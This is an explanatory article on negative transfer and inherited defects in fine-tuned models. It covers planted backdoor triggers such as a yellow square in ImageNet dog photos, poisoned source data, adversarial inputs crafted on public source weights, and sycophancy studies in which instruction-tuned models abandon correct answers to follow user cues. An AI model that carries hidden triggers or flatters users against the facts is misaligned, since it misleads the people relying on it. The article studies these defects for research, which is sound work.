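# Negative transfer and inherited defects when fine-tuning unreliable pre-trained models

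## What does it mean for a pre-trained model to hurt the task it is adapted to?

Fine-tuning means taking a machine-learning model already trained on one dataset and continuing its training on another, usually much smaller one. It is the most common form of transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task for a different task. For example, a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans will usually download a network trained on millions of photographs and adapt it, rather than train an image classifier from scratch. The downloaded network is the source model, and the hospital's problem, with its own data, is the target task. People who adapt a source model usually have its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) but not the data it was trained on.

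Adapting a pre-trained model usually helps. In a small demonstration, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares three ways to learn a target task from only 30 images. A network trained on those images alone reached 63.6% accuracy on average. Keeping a pre-trained network fixed and training a new last layer on top gave 69.5%, and letting the whole pre-trained network adjust gave 76.7%. But the same procedures can make the target model worse than one trained without the source model. They can also carry the source model's faults into a target model that looks better on average. These two harms can occur separately, so they need separate definitions.

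### Risk, and four ways to adapt a model

The risk of a predictor h on the target task is its expected loss on a fresh example from the target distribution:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here x is the input, y the correct answer and ℓ the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Some error may be unavoidable, because the input does not always determine the answer. Excess risk is R(h) minus the lowest risk any predictor could attain. If the best possible predictor is wrong on 5% of cases and a trained model is wrong on 12%, the model's excess risk is 7 percentage points. The unavoidable risk is the same for two models on the same target task, so the difference between their risks equals the difference between their excess risks.

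A deep network turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and a last layer turns the features into an answer. Fixed-feature transfer, or linear probing, freezes everything except a new last layer. Full-network fine-tuning starts from the source weights and lets all of them change. The survey by Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), *Transferability in Deep Learning*, describes fixed features as needing less compute and storage and fine-tuning as generally more accurate. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *EMG-FM-Bench*, which adapted nine pre-trained models to electrical recordings from muscles and averaged accuracy over 19 datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing for the small version of a model named MOMENT (60.1% against 41.9%), but less accurate for the larger version (46.8% against 52.2%).

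Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between these two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each source weight matrix W⁰ and added a trainable correction:

W = W⁰ + BA

B and A are thin matrices whose product has a small rank r, so the correction can act in only r independent directions. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the source model. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A for a rank-4 correction to it have 98,304 in total. The source weights stay unchanged.

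The remaining method, L2-SP, lets every weight move but charges for the distance. Ordinary training often includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that zero is the wrong anchor when a source model is available, and they pulled towards the source weights instead (SP stands for "starting point"). Their penalty, which they add to the usual training loss, is

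Ω(w) = (α/2) ‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2) ‖v‖²

where w⁰ holds the source weights, w the current values of those same weights, and v the weights of the new last layer, which have no source value to return to. The constants α and β set the strength of each pull. On a task of recognising indoor scenes, the change of anchor raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2%.

Li and colleagues also worked out where the penalty leaves the weights, under what they admit are highly simplifying assumptions. Near the best weights for the target loss, that loss can be treated as quadratic and split into independent directions, each with its own curvature λ. Along each direction, the penalised solution is a weighted average: a share λ/(λ+α) of the target optimum and a share α/(λ+α) of the source value, where α is the strength of the penalty. If α = 1, the solution is 90% target optimum in a direction that the target data constrain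 tightly (λ = 9), but 91% source value in a direction they constrain loosely (λ = 0.1). The penalty therefore keeps weights close to their source values wherever the target data carry little information, whether those values are useful or harmful.

### Negative transfer

People had used the phrase "negative transfer" informally for years before Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a definition that one can measure. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data and T the target data. The negative transfer gap is

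R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

that is, the target risk of the algorithm when it uses the source, minus the target risk of the same algorithm without it. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. (Signs vary in the literature. *When to Transfer* (2025) works with a "transfer gain" that is positive when the source helps, and it describes Wang and colleagues' gap as negative when the source does harm, which is backwards.)

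The definition compares the same algorithm with and without the source, so the source is the only thing that differs. If it compared the best algorithm that has the source with the best one that lacks it, negative transfer could never happen, because an algorithm with access to the source can ignore it and do equally well. Comparing a particular transfer method with the best possible target-only method would also fail. Nobody can compute the best possible method's risk, and the comparison counts errors the source did not cause. For example, if a mediocre learner discards the source data and errs on 30% of cases, when the best target-only learner would err on 20%, the 10-point difference would count as negative transfer although nothing was transferred.

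Wang and colleagues intended their definition for algorithms that train on source and target data together. Jiang and colleagues extended it to pre-trained models, where the gap is the risk of the adapted model minus the risk of a model trained from scratch on the target data. This comparison is clean for full fine-tuning, because the same network can start from random weights and go through the same training. Wu and colleagues ran this control and found that pre-training raised average accuracy for six of their nine models and lowered it for three. The larger MOMENT reached 57.3% from random weights and 46.8% from its pre-trained weights, a negative transfer gap of 10.5 points. The matching control is less clear for fixed-feature transfer, since a frozen random network is a very weak baseline. The useful baseline in practice is still a network trained in full on the target data, even though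 the algorithm is then no longer strictly the same.

Whether the source does harm also depends on how much target data there is. Wang and colleagues showed this with Amazon product photographs as the source and SLR photographs of the same 31 kinds of object as the target. They used a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that look alike for both sets of images, and varied the share of target training images that had labels. For the right-hand column below, they also damaged the source data, giving each image a 70% chance of distortion and, separately, a 70% chance of a random label. The gaps are in percentage points of accuracy, and a positive number means that the source did harm.

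| Target training images with labels | Gap, undamaged source | Gap, damaged source |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −17.2 |
| 10% | −28.4 | +1.2 |
| 30% | −1.5 | +8.9 |
| 50% | +4.6 | +18.8 |

With no labels, the target-only learner can do little more than guess, so even a badly damaged source gives better results. As labels are added, this baseline improves, and a source that used to help can start to hurt. At 50% labels, this happened even with the undamaged source. Labels can also make transfer more useful by helping an algorithm work out which parts of the source are relevant, and Wang and colleagues' filter for source data relies on this. In the unfiltered algorithm, however, the improvement in the baseline outweighed this benefit. Whether a source model causes negative transfer therefore also depends on the algorithm and the amount of target data.

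### Average harm and inherited defects

An inherited defect is a specific error, bias or weakness of the source model that remains after adaptation. Risk is an average, so it can improve while such a defect remains. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) count a defect as inherited when inputs that mislead the source model also mislead the model adapted from it. For seven known attacks on image and text models, they measured inheritance rates from 52.58% to 97.85%. The idea extends to biases, which appear more in a pattern of answers than in the answer to any single input.

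Some invented numbers make the difference plain. The target task is to name the animals in photographs from forest cameras, and one photograph in ten is a night shot. A model trained from scratch gets 80% right, by day and by night alike. The source model saw almost no night photographs and gets only 45% of them right. Adaptation could then end in any of four ways:

| | Night-time defect gone | Night-time defect inherited |
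|---|---|---|
| No negative transfer | 90% overall (day 90%, night 90%) | 90% overall (day 95%, night 45%) |
| Negative transfer | 72% overall (day 72%, night 72%) | 72% overall (day 75%, night 45%) |

The troublesome case is at the top right. Overall accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, and a developer who looks only at that number cannot tell this model from the one to its left. Accuracy on day photographs, which make up nine tenths of the total, rose by 15 points, adding 13.5 points to overall accuracy. Accuracy on night photographs fell by 35 points relative to the baseline, but because they are only a tenth of the total, this subtracted only 3.5 points. The model would meet any guarantee of the form "no worse on average than training from scratch" while getting more than half of the night photographs wrong.

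One could describe the night-time failure as negative transfer on a narrower target, which works well enough for subgroups if somebody knows which subgroup to test. This description doesn't work for defects that ordinary target data never expose. If a planted trigger makes the model misbehave but no natural photograph contains the trigger, the defect adds nothing to the target risk. A defect also doesn't have to come from the source, since a network trained from scratch may be just as easy to fool.

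Not every paper separates the two harms. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj et al., 2024) uses "catastrophic inheritance" for every harmful effect of pre-training data, including both lower performance and security holes. *Trustworthy Transfer Learning* (Wu and He, 2025) comes closer to the distinction drawn here, treating how well knowledge transfers as a separate question from whether that knowledge is poisoned or biased.

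### Forgetting is something else again

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of knowledge from earlier tasks while a network learns a new one. Li and colleagues measured it by putting the original last layer back on their fine-tuned networks and testing them on the source task. Accuracy on that task, originally 54.7%, dropped by 24.1 points after fine-tuning on indoor scenes with ordinary weight decay and by 5.3 points with L2-SP.

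Fine-tuning can make a model forget something useful and also leave something harmful in place, which is an inherited defect. Forgetting does not always hurt the target task, since a model adapted to read medical scans does not need to recognise dogs. It hurts when the lost knowledge would have helped, and in bad cases it can cause negative transfer.

The terms get mixed up. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (Nair and Tao, 2026) defines negative transfer as a drop in performance after fine-tuning, often to below the model's score beforehand. A language model with 360 million weights solved 11.5% of the problems in a mathematics test before full fine-tuning and 9.2% after. That is a real failure, but the comparison is with the source model, not with a model trained from scratch. A network of that size trained from scratch on the same 10,000 examples would presumably solve almost none of the problems,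 so the transfer would count as positive by Wang and colleagues' definition.

### How a source model can be unreliable

A source model with no defects can still do harm if its pre-training doesn't match the target task, mostly by lowering average performance. The inputs may look different, the classes may occur in different proportions, or the same input may call for a different answer. In prostate imaging, *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) found that pre-trained models learned faster and ended up better on tasks that resembled their pre-training.

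Problems can also come from the source data. Some labels may be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which label noise in pre-training always hurt performance on data unlike the training set, and noise above 10% hurt it on familiar data as well. The data may also be skewed. The collection behind CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, was capped at 20,000 examples for each of 500,000 visual concepts to keep it balanced, but many concepts still fall short of the cap in collections built that way. Skew can affect values as well as facts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, leaned towards words of agency when built on Meta's Llama and towards words of communion when built on Google's Gemma. It traced both leanings back to the base models.

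A model can also make correct predictions for the wrong reason. If the cows in the source photographs nearly always stand on grass, a network may learn to detect grass. This spurious cue does no harm as long as the cows in the target photographs also nearly always stand on grass, so a test set photographed in the same fields will not reveal it.

An adapted model can also inherit the source model's vulnerability to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small to matter to a person, chosen to raise the model's loss as much as possible. These inputs are easiest to find with access to the model's weights, which anyone can get for a public source model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare such inputs on the source model and then use them against an adapted model whose weights are private.

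A backdoor is a hidden fault that someone deliberately plants in a model, for instance through poisoned training examples, to change its output whenever a trigger appears in the input. The attacker wants the model to do well on all other inputs, because developers choose source models for their accuracy.

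## Why does fine-tuning leave a source model's errors in place?

Fine-tuning changes a model in response to its errors on target examples, so it does nothing to remove a fault that never affects the answers to those examples. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, worked this argument out for a linear model and ran experiments on image classifiers. They define a bias as any input feature to which the source model is highly sensitive, and call its survival after fine-tuning "bias transfer".

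### The argument for a linear model

Take a model that predicts w·x: it multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight and adds up the results. Let the loss on one target example be half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)². The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is

(w·x − y) x

The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error, so the gradient is a multiple of the input. A training step with learning rate η is therefore

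w ← w − η (w·x − y) x

Each step adds some multiple of a target input to the weights. After any number of steps, the total change is still a sum of multiples of target inputs, which means that it lies in their span. Now take a direction u at right angles to every target input. No step can change w·u, so the adapted model responds to u exactly as the source model did. (Salman and colleagues name squared loss but print the gradient of the logistic loss. The conclusion holds for both, since each depends on the weights only through w·x.)

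Fine-tuning on n target examples with d input coordinates leaves at least d − n independent directions unchanged from the source model. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so fine-tuning on 500 such images leaves at least 2,572 directions unchanged.

Suppose a linear model has source weights (1, 0, 2). On the target task, the correct answer is the sum of the first two input coordinates, and the third coordinate is always 0. The first example is (1, 2, 0), with answer 3. The source model predicts 1, so its error is −2, and a step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (1.2, 0.4, 2). Further examples bring the first two weights to 1, but the third stays at 2 because its gradient is zero whenever its input is 0. A model that starts with all weights at zero ends at (1, 1, 0).

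These two models produce the same output for every target input, so the negative transfer gap is zero. But on the input (1, 1, 1), the model trained from zero outputs 2 and the fine-tuned one outputs 4. The fine-tuned model has inherited the whole defect, and no test on ordinary target data can reveal it.

Fine-tuning can also preserve errors involving coordinates that are present in the target inputs. If two coordinates are always equal in those inputs, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to split it. For example, if cows and grass always appear together in the target photographs, the difference between "cow" and "grass" never varies, so the source model's preference for one or the other survives.

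### What can remove the leftover weight

Weight decay shrinks even the weights that the data do not affect, but slowly. With learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 0.01, each step multiplies the third weight by 0.999, so it falls from 2 to about 0.74 after 1,000 steps. Real fine-tuning runs may shrink such weights far less. In one of Salman and colleagues' experiments, on photographs of cats and dogs, the settings amount to about 100 steps with a weight decay of 0.00005, which would shrink an unaffected weight by less than 0.1%. L2-SP would not shrink it at all, because the L2-SP penalty is zero at the source value.

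Target examples that vary the third coordinate work much better. Suppose the coordinate is randomly +1 or −1 in half of them, unrelated to the answer. The third weight then shrinks by 5% per step on average and is about 0.01 after 100 steps. If only one example in a thousand varies the coordinate, the weight is still about 1.8 after 1,000 steps.

Such examples also need to be varied enough to show which weight is wrong. Suppose that training continues from the weights (1, 1, 2) on a single example, with input (1, 1, 1) and correct answer 2. Gradient descent spreads the correction evenly and stops at (⅓, ⅓, 1⅓). The model now fits that example, but the third weight keeps most of its error and the two good weights are worse.

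### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

To test whether deep networks behave similarly, Salman and colleagues planted a bias in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs and left the labels unchanged. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the altered collection and adapted it to several target datasets whose training images had no yellow squares.

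Their measure is the attack success rate:

Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]

C is the classifier, T adds the square to an image x, and y is the correct label. The rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after T adds the square. This rate is above zero even for a model adapted from a clean source, because the square can hide part of the object. The evidence of inheritance is therefore the difference in this rate between models adapted from the altered source and models adapted from a clean one.

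With fixed-feature transfer, the altered source gave a higher attack success rate across the target datasets. With full-network fine-tuning, the difference was smaller but remained. The full-network result depends partly on the architecture. When Salman and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet-18 resisted the square less well under full-network fine-tuning than every other architecture they tried. Under fixed-feature transfer, the bias carried over in all of them.

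In fixed-feature transfer, the fault must lie in the frozen layers, because the new last layer has no source weights to preserve. The linear argument therefore can't directly explain this case. Presumably the square has come to activate features that normally indicate a dog, so a new last layer that relies on those features for its own task will also react to the square.

Putting the square on more of the source photographs made the source model more sensitive to it, but the adapted models showed no clear trend. Even a small share of altered images was enough for the bias to transfer. This fits the linear model badly, because there a source weight of 4 would stay 4 and a source weight of 2 would stay 2, so a stronger bias in the source should mean a stronger one after adaptation. When choosing a source model, a spurious pattern therefore isn't harmless just because it was rare in the source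 data.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to target images in all classes. This worked when the full network was fine-tuned, but only partly when the features were fixed. The result fits the linear argument, since examples that vary a feature can correct the model's response to it if the weights responsible for that response can change.

### People, faces and fences

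Natural biases are less tidy than yellow squares. For the first of their more realistic tests, Salman and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and trained a source model to tell cats from dogs on images where people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They fine-tuned it on 485 new photographs of each animal, none with people in them. The adapted model was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, both with fixed features and with full-network fine-tuning. This is close to the worked example, with people as the third coordinate. (A comparison model whose source data contained no people was slightly sensitive too, perhaps because of other objects that tend to appear alongside people.)

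The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell young faces from old ones. The biased source data held 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. A comparison source had 2,500 of each. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned models from both sources on 10,000 faces, half young and half old, in three versions: only women, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. In all three, and with both ways of adapting, the model from the biased source was more sensitive to gender than the one from the balanced source.

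The result for the version with equal numbers is harder to explain. Its target data vary gender independently of age, and this kind of independent variation removed the yellow square's effect under full-network fine-tuning, yet here some of the bias remained. One possible reason is that gender and age affect many of the same facial features, so a network can fit the training faces without separating the two, much as the linear model could fit (1, 1, 1) without losing its third weight.

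Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned image models can inherit biases, both spurious correlations and the effects of underrepresenting a group. But relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected these biases, often with a negligible effect on performance. Balanced target data can therefore correct inherited biases, but the CelebA result is a good reason to test the adapted model instead of assuming the biases are gone.

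In both of these tests, Salman and colleagues chose source images that would make the bias strong. In their last study, they looked for biases that an ordinary ImageNet model already had. A chain-like pattern laid over any photograph pushed the model towards the answer "chainlink fence", and a yellow circle pushed it towards "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when they laid the same patterns over CIFAR-10 test images, models adapted from ImageNet gave some answers far too often, whether the features were fixed or the full network was fine-tuned. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their answers almost evenly over the ten classes.

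This is the best evidence of the three that ordinary source models pass on their own faults, because it includes a comparison with models trained from scratch. The fence pattern had the same effect on models adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow circle had the same effect on models adapted to aircraft and three other datasets.

A source model doesn't make every bias worse. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that image models relied slightly less on where things appear in the picture after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

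### Where the linear argument stops

The argument does not carry over directly to a network with even two layers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model of the form v·(Bx), where the matrix B turns the input into features and v is the last layer. The gradient for B is again built from target inputs, so the features Bu never change for a direction u that no target input contains. But v does change, so the model's response to u, which is v·(Bu), can change too.

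Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a defect in how the model responds to a coordinate, even if that coordinate never varies in the target data. A version of the earlier example with a single feature shows how. Let B be (1, 0, 2) and v be 1, which gives the same predictions as the source weights in that example. The target inputs vary only in their first coordinate x₁, and the correct answer is 4x₁. With very small steps, v and the first entry of B rise together from 1 to 2, so that their product reaches 4. The third entry of B stays at 2, but because v has doubled, the model's response to the third coordinate doubles from 2 to 4. If the correct answer had been ¼x₁, that response would have halved to 1.

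Kumar and colleagues studied how this uneven updating damages good source features. They call the effect feature distortion: features change for inputs like the target data but not for others, while the same last layer has to serve both. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on test images like the training images, compared with 83% for linear probing. On test images from a different distribution, fine-tuning reached 59% and linear probing 66%.

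Two-layer nonlinear networks behave similarly, at least in the limit of an infinitely wide hidden layer. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) gives equations in which target training changes a hidden unit's response to an input only in proportion to the overlap between that input and the target inputs. If there is no overlap, the unit keeps the response it had after source training, but the last layer again changes.

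In networks with more layers, the directions that training changes are no longer cleanly separated from those it leaves alone. The update to a layer's weights is built from that layer's inputs, which are features computed by the layers below. Images with and without a trigger share many of these features, so target training can alter the response to a trigger that never appears in the target data. Image networks also apply the same weights across the whole image. The first layer of a ResNet takes patches of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, and a few hundred photographs contain enough different patches to span all 147 directions, so training can change any direction in that layer. But it changes rarely used directions slowly, as with the coordinate that varied in one example out of a thousand, and fine-tuning is short. Errors that depend on those directions can therefore persist.

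*CERSA* (2026) compared the weight matrices of a large vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and found their principal directions almost unchanged. This suggests that many inherited faults could remain, though a small change can still matter if it falls in the right place. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) points out that the feature layers can change relatively little when the new last layer starts with small weights. In general, though, full fine-tuning can rotate the source model's feature space and add directions it had missed.

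### What theories of feature learning add

Theories from 2025 and 2026 model how the source features change during target training instead of treating them as fixed. They suggest that a source model also influences which solution training finds when the target data allow several. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied this in diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input coordinate by its own hidden weight and its own output weight. They reset the network's predictions to zero before fine-tuning but kept the size of the hidden weights. Among the solutions that fit the target data, fine-tuning then finds the one with the lowest penalty. The form of the penalty depends on the size of the weights at the start of pre-training and the size of the new output weights.

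In one limiting case, the penalty is

Σ βᵢ² / |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the weight the source model gave to coordinate i and βᵢ is its new weight. Coordinates that the source relied on are cheap to use again. Return to the cows on grass, and let both cues be present in every target photograph of a cow, so that their new weights only need to add up to 1. If the source gave weight 1 to the cow's shape and 4 to the grass, the cheapest solution puts 0.2 on the shape and 0.8 on the grass. In another limiting case, with very large initial weights, the penalty is simply Σ βᵢ² and the split is even, because the source no longer has any influence. The defect survives in the first case even though no source prediction does.

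In a third limiting case, fine-tuning ignores the source model and favours solutions that use few coordinates. Between these extremes, a network can both reuse source features and refine them, and Anguita and colleagues found that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers help it do so. If the source model had too little data to learn its own task properly, these smaller weights could improve the result even when both tasks rely on exactly the same coordinates, because the network could repair what it had learned badly. In a test with ResNets pre-trained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, smaller initial weights in the early layers also improved accuracy, though the differences between individual settings weren't always consistent. The test did not control how far the tasks shared features, so it supports the theory only loosely.

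Inherited weights can also do harm by being too large. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, analysed two-layer image networks whose inputs contain a signal and noise. Part of the signal, u, is common to both tasks, and the rest belongs to one task only. The target network inherits a share ρ of its filters from the source network and starts the others at random. Transfer succeeds if the following quantity is large enough:

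Γ = ρ² N₁ ‖u‖⁴ / (σ₁² σ₂² d)

N₁ is the number of source examples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels in the source and target data, and d is the input dimension. Γ depends on the fourth power of the shared signal's strength, so doubling that strength has the same effect on Γ as using 16 times as much source data.

When the source and target tasks share very little signal, a well-trained source model can reduce accuracy on the target task. Training on plenty of clean source data gives the filters large weights, which amplify noise when the target data contains little of the shared signal. When Yuan and colleagues removed the shared signal altogether in simulations with 1,000 source and 100 target examples, accuracy fell below that of a network trained from scratch.

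Their tests on real photographs showed only gains. On 20 classes of CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 reached 68.35% accuracy from scratch, 70.95% with weights from a source trained on 40 other classes, and 80.35% when the source had 80. (The larger source also had more variety, so this doesn't isolate the effect of N₁.)

Lauditi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about average harm by a different approach. In a linear version of their theory, a source with unlimited data gives the network one strong feature, and the benefit of transfer depends on the square of the alignment between source and target. A source whose answers all have the wrong sign is then exactly as useful as a correct one, because the new last layer can flip the sign. When source data is scarce, the learned feature contains noise, and transfer can hurt. In their nonlinear experiments with scarce source data, letting the features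 keep changing on the target task often worked better than holding them fixed.

That advice conflicts with the aim of protecting good features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) considers a target task that needs one new feature and m features the source has learned perfectly. The last layer learns much faster than the hidden layer. The unused hidden unit starts with a very small weight, so its direction changes quickly, while the inherited features stay almost still. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of target examples needed grows with the input dimension d but not with m. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples.

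In a simulation with 20 inherited features, this method and L2-SP both learned the new feature with little damage to the old ones. Ordinary full fine-tuning and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning both distorted the old features and did worse on test data. Kumar and colleagues had recommended the two-step method, and it had worked well on their ten datasets. In this simulation, however, the last layer had to readjust as the new feature appeared, and the old features shifted with it.

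All of this assumes that the inherited features are correct. A wrong feature would be protected in the hidden layer in the same way. Fine-tuning could reduce the last layer's weight on it if it caused errors on target examples, but a feature that responds only to a trigger or another pattern absent from the target data would cause no such errors.

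## Which defects of large pre-trained models survive fine-tuning in practice?

Most of the defects in a model trained on billions of web pages are accidental, and nobody has a full list of them. Researchers therefore pick a defect they can measure, such as a stereotype or a weakness to altered images, and test for it before and after adaptation. To show that the adapted model inherited the defect, they must also rule out that the target data or the adaptation itself introduced it, and few studies take all these steps.

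### Catastrophic inheritance

Chen and colleagues, who use "catastrophic inheritance" for every harmful effect of pre-training data, write the idea as a function:

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

The inner function f gives the source model, which depends on the pre-training data D_up, the network M and the pre-training method A_up. The outer function g gives the harm after adaptation, which depends on the source model, the target data D_down and the adaptation method A_down. Chen and colleagues treat the form of both functions as an open problem, so the formula makes no predictions, but it is useful as a checklist. Two studies of the same source model can disagree about a defect because they used different target data or adaptation methods.

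Chen and colleagues' framework calls for tracing failures back to the pre-training data, which ordinary tests of target accuracy don't do. They sort the causes into low-quality data (duplicates, wrong labels, leaked test questions), skewed data and unethical content. They propose adding known faults to clean pre-training data, tracking the effects, explaining them through changes in the model's features, and then reducing them without retraining the source model. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no new measurements.

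Their examples also show how broad the term is. In one, GPT-3.5 answered medical questions less accurately in languages other than English. This is a fault in a source model, but the example doesn't show whether it would survive fine-tuning. In another, fine-tuning on only ten examples weakened a language model's safety training. Here adaptation damaged a good property of the source model, which is closer to forgetting than to inheritance.

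### Cognitive biases

People often prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although both describe the same odds. Language models show similar cognitive biases, which could come from pre-training or from instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates the two sources with an experiment called cross-tuning.

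Itzhak and colleagues took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different instruction datasets. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave twelve models. Models should resemble others tuned on the same data if the instruction data determine their biases, or others with the same base if pre-training does.

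Itzhak and colleagues scored each bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. In the test for anchoring, for example, one version asks what level of resources to allocate, and the other first asks whether it should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. This gave each model 32 scores, one per bias, and the researchers then checked which models had similar scores.

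The lists clustered by base model. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models lie closer to their own group than to the other group. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations, showed the same pattern. This replication is useful because those models had gone through full fine-tuning, whereas Itzhak and colleagues had tuned their own with LoRA to save compute.

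The effect is real but fairly small. The average distance between models with different bases was 12% larger than between models with the same base. The corresponding figure for instruction data was 4%. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so pre-training data doesn't account for all of the base model's effect.

The inherited bias is also unusual because the base models hardly showed it. One test measures whether a conclusion's believability sways a model's judgement of a valid argument. OLMo scored 0.04 before its original instruction tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, the scores stayed negative for most OLMo models and positive for most T5 models. They attribute this to a "latent bias" that pre-training creates and tuning brings out, though they assume this bias exists and don't measure it directly.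 If they are right, a developer who tested only the base model would have seen little sign of it.

### Sycophancy

Instruction-tuned models often give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five families of open-weight models for this weakness in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. The cues were suggestions from the user, distracting facts, badly chosen worked examples or a fake earlier answer by the model. A "flip" is a question that the model answers correctly without the cue but gets wrong by following it.

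| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the weakness appeared almost entirely after pre-training. These are counts rather than rates, and a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to lose. That probably explains only a small part of such large gaps.

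A base model could still represent the cues internally without acting on them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the base model's activations to predict whether the tuned model would change its answer to a question or keep it. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random question of the first kind above a random question of the second, so guessing scores 0.5. Because the classifier could also use differences in question difficulty, they repeated the test without the cues. In the four families, the cues improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the tuned models, a similar classifier beat guessing by 0.20 to 0.31. The base models therefore contain a weak trace of the bias, clearest for direct suggestions from the user.

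Qwen2.5 is the exception, since its base model flipped more often than its tuned one. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pre-training data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, but they could not test it. If it did, a base model can pick up an assistant's faults through its pre-training data, even when the two models share no weights.

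These results may be compatible with those of "Planted in Pretraining", by Itzhak and colleagues, despite that paper's title. Both groups found base models that were mostly close to neutral before tuning. Itzhak and colleagues then asked whether the base model influences which biases tuning produces, a question that Gupta and colleagues didn't address because they never swapped the tuning data. Tuning could produce sycophancy in nearly every model while the base model still influences how strong it is. The origin of sycophancy matters less to a developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model, because the source model already has the defect.

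### Social bias in language models

The "bias transfer hypothesis" is the idea that stereotypes learned in pre-training reappear as harmful behaviour in the adapted model. Steed and colleagues named it in 2022, and studies have found evidence both for and against it.

Some of the best recent evidence that stereotype bias can survive fine-tuning comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who analysed more than 780 checkpoints (versions of models saved at different points in training) in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. Their tests pair a stereotyped sentence with an altered one, such as a sentence describing Italy as full of lazy people and another describing it as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, so 50% is neutral. In the version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, most of the rise in the bias score happened in the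 first 7% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. The overall score then changed little, even during instruction tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed.

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the tuned models still represent the stereotypes in the same way. They added noise to the model's input for the word naming the group, such as "Italy", which disrupts the preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the model's original internal activations at one place at a time and measured how much of the preference returned:

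NIE = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's average preference for the stereotyped sentence, measured in log-probability. A value of 1 means the preference was fully restored, and 0 means none of it was. Activations copied from the base model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own activations did. Tuning had therefore left the representation largely intact, at least in the three model families tested this way, all with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

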